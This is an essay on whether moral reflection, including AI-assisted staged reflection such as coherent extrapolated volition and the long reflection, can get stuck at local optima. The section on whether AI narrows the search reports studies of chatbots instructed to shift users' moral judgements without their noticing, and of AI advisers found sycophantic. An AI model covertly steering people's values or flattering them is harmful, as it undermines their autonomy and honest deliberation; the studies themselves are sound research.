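Some people came to support votes for women by living with the change, so their moral beliefs changed as well as the law. Moral beliefs depend on one another, much as institutions do, so someone who improves them one at a time might also get stuck at a local optimum. Gaus's landscape is made up of societies, so applying it to beliefs extends his argument beyond the subject he designed it for.

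### From societies to beliefs

In a landscape of moral beliefs, each point is a set of judgements and principles that someone could hold together. The distance between two points is the number of beliefs a person would have to change to move from one to the other. A step is a small revision, such as giving up a judgement or adding an exception to a principle.

It is less obvious what height should represent. One candidate is coherence, or how well a person's beliefs fit together and support one another. Another is truth, if moral beliefs can be true. A position can be more coherent than every similar position and still be false.

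Suppose someone believes, as some followers of Descartes did in the seventeenth century, that animals feel no pain. She also holds the principle that cutting open a live dog is wrong if and only if the dog can feel pain. Her beliefs about whether the dog can feel pain and whether cutting it open is wrong can be combined in four ways.

| Can dogs feel pain? | Is cutting open a live dog wrong? | Consistent with her principle? |
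|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

She starts in the first row. Changing either answer alone would make her inconsistent, so her position is a local optimum of coherence, just as the suburban house with a car was for the family. The last row is equally coherent and, unlike in the first, the factual beliefs about dogs are true. But coherence among these beliefs gives her no reason to move there.

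### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers think people should improve their moral beliefs by seeking reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted her judgements and principles to one another until they fit. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and Rawls named it and brought it into ethics.

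People can revise either their principles or their judgements about particular cases. Someone who thinks people must always keep their promises may realise that she would break one to save a life, and add an exception to her principle. Someone who feels no duty to help distant strangers may find no principle that distinguishes them from a child drowning in front of her, and give up her judgement about the strangers.

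Judgements can be about general matters as well as particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have them "at all levels of generality". A person's judgements are the views they actually hold, and principles are a proposed systematic statement of those views.

A narrow reflective equilibrium includes only judgements and principles, while a wide one also includes background theories, such as those of psychology or economics. The woman in the example can stay in a narrow equilibrium in the first row. To reach a wide equilibrium, she would have to consider what biologists know about dogs' nervous systems, which would push her toward the last row. Wide reflection can thus expose a factual mistake that sustains a moral view. It is less clear that it would help someone who had the facts right but didn't care about dogs.

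### A model of the process

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this loose description into a model that a computer can run. They represent a topic by a list of sentences, the negations of those sentences, and the arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and she may have no view about some of the others. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good her position is:

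- **Account (A)** is higher the more closely her commitments match what her theory implies.
- **Systematicity (S)** is higher if her theory implies a lot with few principles.
- **Faithfulness (F)** is higher the more of her starting commitments she keeps.

The overall score is a weighted average,

Z = α_A A + α_S S + α_F F

where the weights add up to 1. Faithfulness, for example, is 1 − (*l*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences (not counting negations) and *l* is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed. Because of the square, a first departure costs little and later ones cost more.

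The person begins by choosing the theory that scores best with her starting commitments. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that score best with it. She alternates between these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops.

In one example, the topic has seven sentences, including two rival principles. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The person starts with three judgements that all follow from the first principle, but she also accepts the second principle, which contradicts one of them. She adopts the first principle as her theory, which gives her a score of 0.982. She then rejects the second principle and accepts everything that the first implies, which raises her score to 0.998, the global optimum.

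By the same formula, the landscape also has a lower peak. If she had instead organised her beliefs around the second principle and accepted everything it implies, she would score 0.992. No other theory would fit those commitments as well, and no other commitments would score higher with that theory. She could reach 0.998 only by changing both at once. The process does not lead to this lower peak from her actual starting point, but someone already there would stay there.

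### How often does reflection get stuck?

Beisbart and colleagues ran simulations on this seven-sentence topic from 500 random starting points, and 95 per cent of the end points were global optima. When they instead varied the weights at random, the share was 88 per cent. The rest fell short because each revision improves either the theory or the commitments, but not both.

At each step, however, the simulated person compares every possible theory or every possible combination of commitments, which no real person could do. One philosopher used 25 sentences to reconstruct a famous article on the trolley problem, the question of when someone may sacrifice one life to save several. A person can accept, reject or have no view about each sentence, which makes about 850 billion combinations.

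Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested what happens when people take smaller steps. In two of the four versions of the model they tested, the person can change her attitude to only one sentence at each step. Each topic had six to nine sentences. They combined the four versions with 200 randomly generated sets of arguments, 20 starting points for each topic size and 36 sets of weights, which gave 576,000 set-ups. The table shows how often the process ended at a global optimum.

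| Scoring | Any revision allowed | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Original (penalties grow with the square of the mismatch) | 75% | 35% |
| Linear (penalties grow in proportion to the mismatch) | 73% | 54% |

With the original scoring, a person who reflected in small steps missed the best position about two times in three. Small steps also did worse as topics grew, while the success of large steps hardly changed.

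The results also resemble Kauffman's in how they vary with complexity. People who took small steps seemed to do worse when arguments had two premises rather than one, though Freivogel and Cacean advise caution because they had few sets of arguments of each kind. An argument with more premises links more beliefs, much as a higher K links more parts of a system.

These figures don't measure how often real people get stuck. The topics were tiny, the arguments were random, and the success rate depended heavily on the weights. With linear scoring, small steps did as well as large ones when systematicity counted for more than account. In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean say they have no solid basis for extrapolating to larger topics. They also note that changing one sentence at a time may miss sensible revisions that involve several premises. They suggest studying backtracking from dead ends,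 which real people sometimes do.

There is some reason to think that real ethical positions are hard to leave. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram 2014) discusses a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji that starts from how hard it is to dislodge a well-developed ethical view with considerations its holder accepts. For instance, a utilitarian who has spent years answering objections has an answer ready for most new ones. We would expect this if the utilitarian were at a local optimum of coherence, but also if the utilitarian were right.

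### How far the end depends on the start

It would matter less that some people get stuck if everyone who reflected well reached the same position. Researchers have also used the original model to study this. They generated 13,000 topics of seven sentences and gave each one two random starting points. They looked only at what they call full equilibria, where the score is as high as possible and the person accepts exactly what her theory implies. In 2,444 topics, each starting point led to a single full equilibrium. Both led to the same one in 648 of these topics, or 27 per cent.

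Reflection did bring people closer together. Among the pairs that reached full equilibria, only 7 per cent started with compatible commitments, meaning ones they could combine without contradiction. After reflection, 31 per cent were compatible. But reflection can also divide people, since 17 per cent of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

In a further experiment with 30 topics, the researchers tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical topic, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. Even so, in all 30 topics, every sentence accepted in some equilibria was rejected in others.

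Every full equilibrium is a global optimum for the person who reaches it, so this disagreement does not come from anyone getting stuck at a local optimum. Each person's score depends partly on how faithful she stays to her own starting commitments. People who start with different commitments are therefore climbing different landscapes, and searching more thoroughly would not bring them to the same peak. In Gaus's model, by contrast, two people with the same perspective see the same landscape wherever their societies start.

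Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* examines the long-standing objection that the method is too conservative. Someone who begins with prejudices may end up with a tidy system of prejudices. In the model, the extent of this depends on the weight of faithfulness. With linear scoring, if faithfulness counts for more than account, the best position keeps all her starting commitments. Lowering the weight lets her move further away, but Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons not to remove it altogether. Her starting commitments may have some credibility of their own, and if she abandons too many of them, she may no longer be thinking about the same topic.

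*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a separate model and suggests that the problem is not limited to this way of scoring positions. In its simulations, every person is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but getting a community to converge on a small number of equilibria is surprisingly hard.

How much this matters depends on what reflection is for. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, discuss an objection by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath that reaching equilibrium is not enough where views can be true or false. If two people reach incompatible equilibria about whether eating meat is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken. Beisbart and Brun defend the view that the method provides a kind of justification suited to understanding a subject. That makes it easier to accept several equilibria, since two people can understand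 a subject in different ways, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to eat meat.

### Carlsmith on idealized values

Some philosophers avoid the gap between equilibrium and truth by defining value by the result of reflection. On the view the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "idealizing subjectivism", something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process that improved her, for instance by giving her all the relevant information. This explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if no moral facts exist independently of them. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a man wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way.

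In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) finds the view attractive but argues that it cannot supply a single authoritative standard. Different ways of idealizing a person may give her different values, and there may be no neutral way to choose between them. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Egoism may be right for her if her idealized self has read it, and altruism may be right if not. She would now call the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would call it an insight. She cannot choose between the two selves by asking which has the correct values, because on this view the idealization is supposed to determine which values are correct.

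Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to look for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks, such as giving her full information. But the result may depend on the order she learns things in, and information alone does not tell her how to settle conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. Full information would also require a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons no human could understand, while the present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. He doubts that the larger mind's knowledge settles which of the two he should follow.

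Another option is to use the procedure she now favours. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to value, and this option implies that she cannot be mistaken about the procedure. The remaining option is to use the procedure her idealized self would favour, which is circular because we need a procedure to identify that self. Requiring that the person a procedure produces approve of it does not help, since successful brainwashing could pass that test.

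A defender can hope that most sensible procedures lead to similar values, or accept that the answer is partly indeterminate. Carlsmith thinks the second response has some merit. He expects that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats, so he can call torturing cats a mistake without deciding which self has authority. Where these selves disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to trust, and that such choices help create his values.

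His argument affects what it means to be stuck. A local optimum is a trap only if a better position exists, and the altruist and the egoist disagree about which position is better. If values depend on the chosen procedure, each procedure produces a different landscape, and a peak in one may be a valley in another. Someone who believes in independent moral truths can still say that one of the two is stuck, but must explain how to tell which. Wiens's complaint that the mountain image takes the heights for granted therefore applies to moral beliefs at least as strongly as to societies.

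### Which of Gaus's premises carry over?

None of these philosophers sets out to test Gaus's argument, so how well it applies to beliefs has to be inferred from their work. His premise that interdependence creates several peaks carries over best. The simulations show that the arguments connecting beliefs can leave a person at a local optimum, especially if she revises one belief at a time. They also suggest that the best position usually lies several revisions from where she starts, much as Gaus expects the ideal to lie outside a society's neighbourhood. But nobody has measured how rugged the landscape is for either beliefs or societies.

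Gaus's claim that people understand only what is close to them applies less well to moral reflection. Nobody can visit a society that has never existed, but people already hold many different moral views and have written books defending them. A Christian can study Buddhist ethics in detail without giving up any of her beliefs. She may still find it hard to predict how convincing it would seem after years of practising it, and she can't learn from any book how morality would look to Carlsmith's galaxy-sized mind.

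The Choice changes most in the move from societies to moral reflection. A society that becomes less just on its way to the ideal harms its members, whereas someone who considers an implausible principle for an afternoon harms nobody. If the principle leads nowhere, she can return to her old view, having lost little but time. By the break-even calculation, even a small chance of success can justify an attempt that risks so little. The reasoning that makes Gaus cautious about pursuing distant societies therefore supports exploring distant moral ideas.

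This advantage depends on being able to return. The altruist who reads the novel could go back to her old values but would no longer want to, because reading it changed the standard she uses to compare the two positions. Considering a view is safer than undergoing an experience that makes a person hold it, but people can't always tell in advance which they are about to do.

Height is also harder to observe among beliefs than among societies. A government can at least measure a reform's effect on poverty, for example. Someone who tries out a new moral view can check whether it contradicts her other beliefs, but she has no comparable way to measure whether it is true. She has to rely on her moral judgements, including some she has just revised. Talking to people who did not make the same revisions may help, for the reason Gaus gives in favour of diversity.

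Exploring a new moral view risks little only while the view remains a thought. Once a judge sentences people by it, or a legislature writes it into law, others bear the consequences if it is wrong, and The Choice applies as it does to any other reform.

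## What does the landscape picture imply for AI-assisted moral reflection done in stages?

The difference between considering a moral view and acting on it matters for several proposals in which humanity would use advanced AI to work out what it values before making decisions that shape the distant future. Most involve some form of *staged reflection*, moral inquiry in which each step starts from the conclusions or institutions that the last one left. The proposals do not rest on Gaus's model, so its implications for them are inferences.

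### Destinations and waystations

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the earliest proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed giving a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, the goal of finding out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acting on the wishes that people would then share. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A respects his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

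Yudkowsky also considers how far such reasoning departs from what a person now thinks. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree after an explanation, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks distant wishes should count much more as warnings against doing something than as reasons to do it. If our remote successors would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, we should hesitate to destroy the cheesecake that exists, but we would have little reason to fill the world with it. Gaus distrusts distant ideals on similar grounds, though he doubts our predictions about societies, whereas Yudkowsky's doubts are about predicting ourselves.

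Yudkowsky proposes a starting procedure rather than a final society. He calls it an "initial dynamic", and its purpose is to work out what humanity would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a constitution, a different AI or something else. He accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each approved by its own standards, or might all lead to the same one. In landscape terms, he left open how many peaks there are. A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals.

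The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. In 2018 MacAskill suggested it might take 10,000 years. Stefan Torges (2026) reports in *How long is the long reflection?* that some people now think AI could shorten it to months or even weeks.

MacAskill has since developed a more general idea. In *Better Futures* (2025) he asked how to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing its extinction. He recommends aiming for a *viatopia*. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes this as a state of society "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future may be. It might include material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values,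 and a wide range of futures that remain possible. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia.

MacAskill's viatopia is meant to avoid two mistakes. Utopians pick a final society and head for it, although past utopias mostly look dreadful to later generations. Popper's piecemeal reformers fix one urgent problem after another, and MacAskill compares them to an algorithm that takes any small step uphill, regardless of which hill is highest. He shares Simmons's worry about climbing blindly, and he also worries that ideals change. He suggests that lost travellers should move to higher ground, where they can survey the terrain. But height stands for justice in Gaus's landscape, and the nearest high ground there may be a poor peak. The advice works only if height instead stands for how much of the terrain people can see and reach.

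The notes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, define a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge today. If that outcome is worth 100 and the only alternative is worth 0, a society with an even chance of each would qualify. So would a society that was certain to settle at 60 and could never do better. Under this definition, a viatopia can therefore be a local optimum, which conflicts with calling it a waystation. Recognising a viatopia would also require estimating the value of distant futures, which Gaus doubts anyone can do.

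None of these proposals describes an ideal society. Coherent extrapolated volition comes closest, because it defines a destination indirectly, as whatever humanity would want. The long reflection is a way of looking for a destination, and a viatopia is a good position from which to continue.

### Three stages of reflection about farm animals

An invented example shows how reflection in stages can go wrong. An assembly with AI advisers is working out how people should treat farm animals. At each stage it considers the moral views closest to its current one, adopts whichever looks best and turns it into law. Each view has a score for how just society would be if people acted on it. The scores are invented too, and the argument does not depend on whether they are right about animals.

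| Moral view | Score | Closest views |
|---|---|---|
| **Present practice:** farmers may treat animals as they do now | 50 | Good lives, Less meat |
| **Good lives:** people may kill animals for food if the animals have lived well | 60 | Present practice, Painless deaths |
| **Painless deaths:** the animals must also die without pain or fear | 66 | Good lives |
| **Less meat:** people should eat less meat, with the state's help | 56 | Present practice, No farming |
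| **No farming:** people should not raise animals for food | 90 | Less meat |

At the first stage, the assembly chooses Good lives, at 60, over Less meat, at 56, and pays farmers to build larger barns. At the second, it adopts Painless deaths, at 66. At the third, the only close view scores 60, so the assembly concludes that it has finished. It chose the best close view every time, but it would have reached 90 at the second stage if it had started with Less meat.

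This assembly can turn back, but it would have to pass through 60, 50 and 56 to reach 90, and members who compare only close views will see no reason to do so. Better advice could solve this problem. But suppose the assembly had also promised farmers thirty years of payments to persuade them to build. If it later discovered the view worth 90, it could do little about it for decades, however good its advisers were.

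The early decision could also change how people judge later ones. After years of eating meat they consider humane, the members might score No farming at 55. If developers had trained the AI advisers on the assembly's earlier conclusions, the advisers might score it similarly. The assembly would then consider the better view and reject it, much as Carlsmith's altruist, after reading the novel, no longer wanted her old values back.

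The result changes if the assembly tests its conclusions before it acts on them. It could think two steps ahead on each branch, and so compare 66 with 90 instead of 60 with 56. Its advisers might not be sure that a society without animal farming would work that well. If a failed attempt would leave the country at 56, trying for 90 is better on average than settling for 66 as long as the chance of success is above 10/34, or about 29 per cent. If the country could go back after a failure and take the other branch, any chance of success would justify trying, leaving aside the harm from the delay. The assembly could also learn more by trying Less meat in one region first.

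### Long steps in thought and short steps in law

The example suggests some rules for staged reflection, but these are inferences from the model, and nobody has tested them in practice.

One approach is to consider large changes in moral views but change the law in small steps. In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, small revisions often missed the best position, and an AI could work through combinations of revisions that no person would have time to consider. Yudkowsky met a related problem while writing his essay. He had proposed that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, but then worried that this rule would make it too hard to move far from the programmers' first attempt. He decided that the starting procedure should include the rule only if it did not hinder such large changes.

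Early laws should also be easy to undo. Yudkowsky wrote that "initial dynamics should not start out having already taken one-way steps". A step can be one-way even if it looks temporary. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure another forty. So people judging whether a measure is reversible have to ask who gains power from it, as well as whether a legislature could repeal it. Delay can also close options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes early-closing windows of opportunity among the things to consider before leaving a problem for future AI to solve.

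Separate groups could explore different branches. If two regions in the example had started differently, one would be at 66 after two stages and the other at 90, and the first could copy the second if it had not tied itself to its farmers. MacAskill mentions Nozick's idea of many communities that pursue different visions, may not impose them on others, and must let people leave. In MacAskill's own version, free choice would let the best societies win out over time. That might work for people, but the animals in the example cannot move to another community. The groups would also need different advisers, because if they all consulted the same AI model, they might get stuck in the same places, as copies of one solver do in Hong and Page's theorem.

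Deciding when to stop is harder. The assembly stopped because it saw no improvement nearby, but the same would be true at any local optimum, even a poor one. Agreement among groups with different starting points and advisers would be a better reason to stop, though the groups could still share a mistake.

Reflection done in stages also has to be renewed at each stage. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the country leading in AI could pause development for a month to think, then decide whether to extend the pause. Suppose each extension has a 90 per cent chance of being approved, independently of the others. A pause renewed every month then has only a 31 per cent chance of lasting a year, because it has to survive eleven votes. If the periods instead double, from one month to two, four and eight, the pause needs only three votes to last fifteen months, and its chance of doing so is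 73 per cent. The same applies to the world government. If its terms double from ten years, it needs only five renewals to last 630 years, and at 90 per cent each it has a 59 per cent chance of getting them all. Lengthening the extensions would thus make a period of reflection more likely to last, but it would also help whoever was in charge of it to stay in charge.

### Does AI widen the neighbourhood?

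Thinking two steps ahead is useful only if someone can predict where those steps lead. If AI could make such predictions much better than people can, more distant views and societies would come within the neighbourhood, and Gaus's case against aiming at them would weaken.

AI now forecasts near events about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares professional forecasters with AI bots in a Metaculus tournament. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better individually than every bot. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate test to compare AI models with people who have outstanding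 forecasting records.

A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so the bots' numbers did not make up for their lower quality. The contest tested probability judgments rather than the search for better options, so the result does not contradict the theorem about diverse problem solvers. It is still a reason not to consult a crowd of AI advisers merely because it is large.

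We can learn little from these results about unfamiliar institutions. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events that resolved between January and May 2026. A bot that does well on such questions might help the assembly predict whether a tax on meat is likely to pass this year. Its record is no evidence that it could predict how a country would live a generation after giving up animal farming. Tetlock's experts did worst on the longer-range questions, and it will take years to find out whether AI does better on them.

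AI has thus shown that it can predict outcomes within the neighbourhood as well as the best human forecasters, but not that it can predict further out than they can. This may even make The Choice more common, because nearby gains will look better by comparison if people become surer of them while remaining as unsure as before about distant ones. AI might still help people assess distant possibilities in other ways, such as by modelling how institutions interact or making trials cheaper to run and study.

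Torges distinguishes learning, or coming to more accurate beliefs, from what he calls becoming, or changing what one values. He thinks AI can enormously speed up learning but not becoming. Suppose an AI simulates his future and reports that he would want to fill the world with a particular crystalline structure if he reflected more. He does not want that now, and hearing the report does not make him want it. To acquire the new value, he would have to go through the experiences that lead to it, which takes human time. Predicting his choice does not help either. If the prediction stays true after he hears it, either he would have made the same choice anyway or the prediction determined it.

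Torges's argument is strongest if there are no moral facts to discover. He grants that if there are, AI could help people find them sooner, though people would still have to care about them. Even without such facts, a report of what one would later think can be a reason to reconsider. If the AI predicted that most members of the assembly would oppose animal farming after visiting the farms, they could visit some. This is compatible with Torges's view that AI could act as a mentor or coach. But on his view, the assembly could not adopt the distant conclusion just because a reliable AI had reported it, and the long reflection would have to take longer than the most optimistic estimates.

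### Does AI narrow the search?

AI advisers could also reduce the variety of views that people consider. If millions of people consulted the same few models and their views all shifted slightly in the same direction, a society might settle on one peak before anyone had explored the others.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their moral judgements whether or not it came with an argument. That is worrying for staged reflection, which is supposed to change people's minds through reasons.

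*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) looked at how long such changes last. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as intended. The effects were moderate to very large (Cohen's *d* between 0.74 and 1.58) and had grown two weeks later. The participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The control conversations changed nothing, so the danger here comes from whoever writes the instructions rather than from every conversation with an AI.

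Changes in judgement may not lead to changes in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking to an AI, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Each person made one decision after at most one discussion, so the experiment cannot show what years of consulting the same adviser would do.

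Staged reflection would be partly collective, so AI's effect on group discussion matters too. In 2024 researchers introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts a statement from a group's opinions and revises it after members criticise it. According to the review *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it helped people find common ground better than human mediators did and left groups less divided. Its first drafts represented majority and minority opinions in proportion, while its revised drafts tended to give minorities extra weight, which could help preserve unusual views. But in a representative British sample, separate groups also moved in the same direction on some topics. They may all have found the better argument, or the shared mediator may have led them to the same peak. Either way, they were less independent than parallel groups ought to be.

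In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asks questions without offering conclusions. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Discussions were better after the chatbot than after the video (*d* = 0.31) or the writing exercise (*d* = 0.27), mainly in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human ratings of 108 messages.

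The table shows what happened to opinions, on a seven-point scale.

| Before the discussion | Average change in a person's opinion over the whole experiment | Fall in the distance between a group's most extreme opinions during discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing exercise | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 0.79 | 0.37 |

People who used the chatbot changed their minds no more than the others overall, and not in any distinctive direction, but they did more of the changing before the discussion started. Their groups also came closer to agreement, though Li and colleagues report no test of whether the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Closer agreement might mean that group members understood one another better, or that they gave up a good minority view. The experiment can't show which happened, because nobody knows the right answer about facial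 recognition.

Other experiments point toward less division. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants on a five-by-five grid, where they chose and revised statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Grids with equal proportions of people and AIs ended up less polarised than grids of people alone, though the researchers call this result preliminary. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) studied 711 people in short group discussions, some with AI suggestions for what to write, and found that the suggestions could reduce how far people separated by opinion. If AI keeps people with different opinions in contact, it may support the chains of communication that Gaus hoped would carry ideas between distant perspectives.

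Less polarisation does not necessarily mean less variety, though, since a friendly group may have more ideas than one split into two hostile camps. These experiments mostly measured how far apart people were on questions the researchers had chosen. To find out whether AI narrows the search, someone would have to compare the number of distinct proposals from groups that share an adviser with the number from groups that do not. The present evidence suggests that a chatbot can open up a discussion or steer it, depending on its instructions.

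### Does caution protect a poor starting point?

AI developers already have to choose values for their systems before anyone has finished reflecting on what those values should be. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. It also gives general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In landscape terms, this treats the first set of values as a place from which people can still move, which helps only if the people in charge can recognise better values.

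Provisional values and small, reversible steps can favour whatever exists already. Yudkowsky points out that people still alive remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he asks whether later generations will see us as barbarians too. If our starting point is that bad, every year of careful reflection prolongs a serious wrong. His rule that it should be easier to block a change than to make one would then be dangerous to give to living people, because slaveholders in a slave society could use it to block abolition. He would apply the rule to what people would want if they were wiser, and would count the slaves' wishes as well, but a real assembly has to work with its existing members.

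Suppose the assembly in the farming example spends ten years reflecting while keeping present practice, which scores 50. If it then moves to No farming, its average score over fifty years is 82. If it finds nothing better and adopts Painless deaths, the average is 62.8. Had it adopted Painless deaths at once and stopped there, the average would have been 66. (These figures ignore the steps in between.) Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of finding and reaching the better view is above one in six.

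But the assembly does not have to leave the animals as they are while it thinks. If it adopts Painless deaths immediately, without the thirty-year promise to farmers, and moves to No farming after ten years, the average rises to 85.2. If it never finds the better view, it still gets 66. So the assembly can be cautious about commitments that are hard to undo and still act quickly against present wrongs, even with large changes, as long as the quick action does not create interests or habits that block the larger change later. Some people will say it always does. Campaigners against animal farming already disagree about whether better barns bring its end closer or make people comfortable with it.
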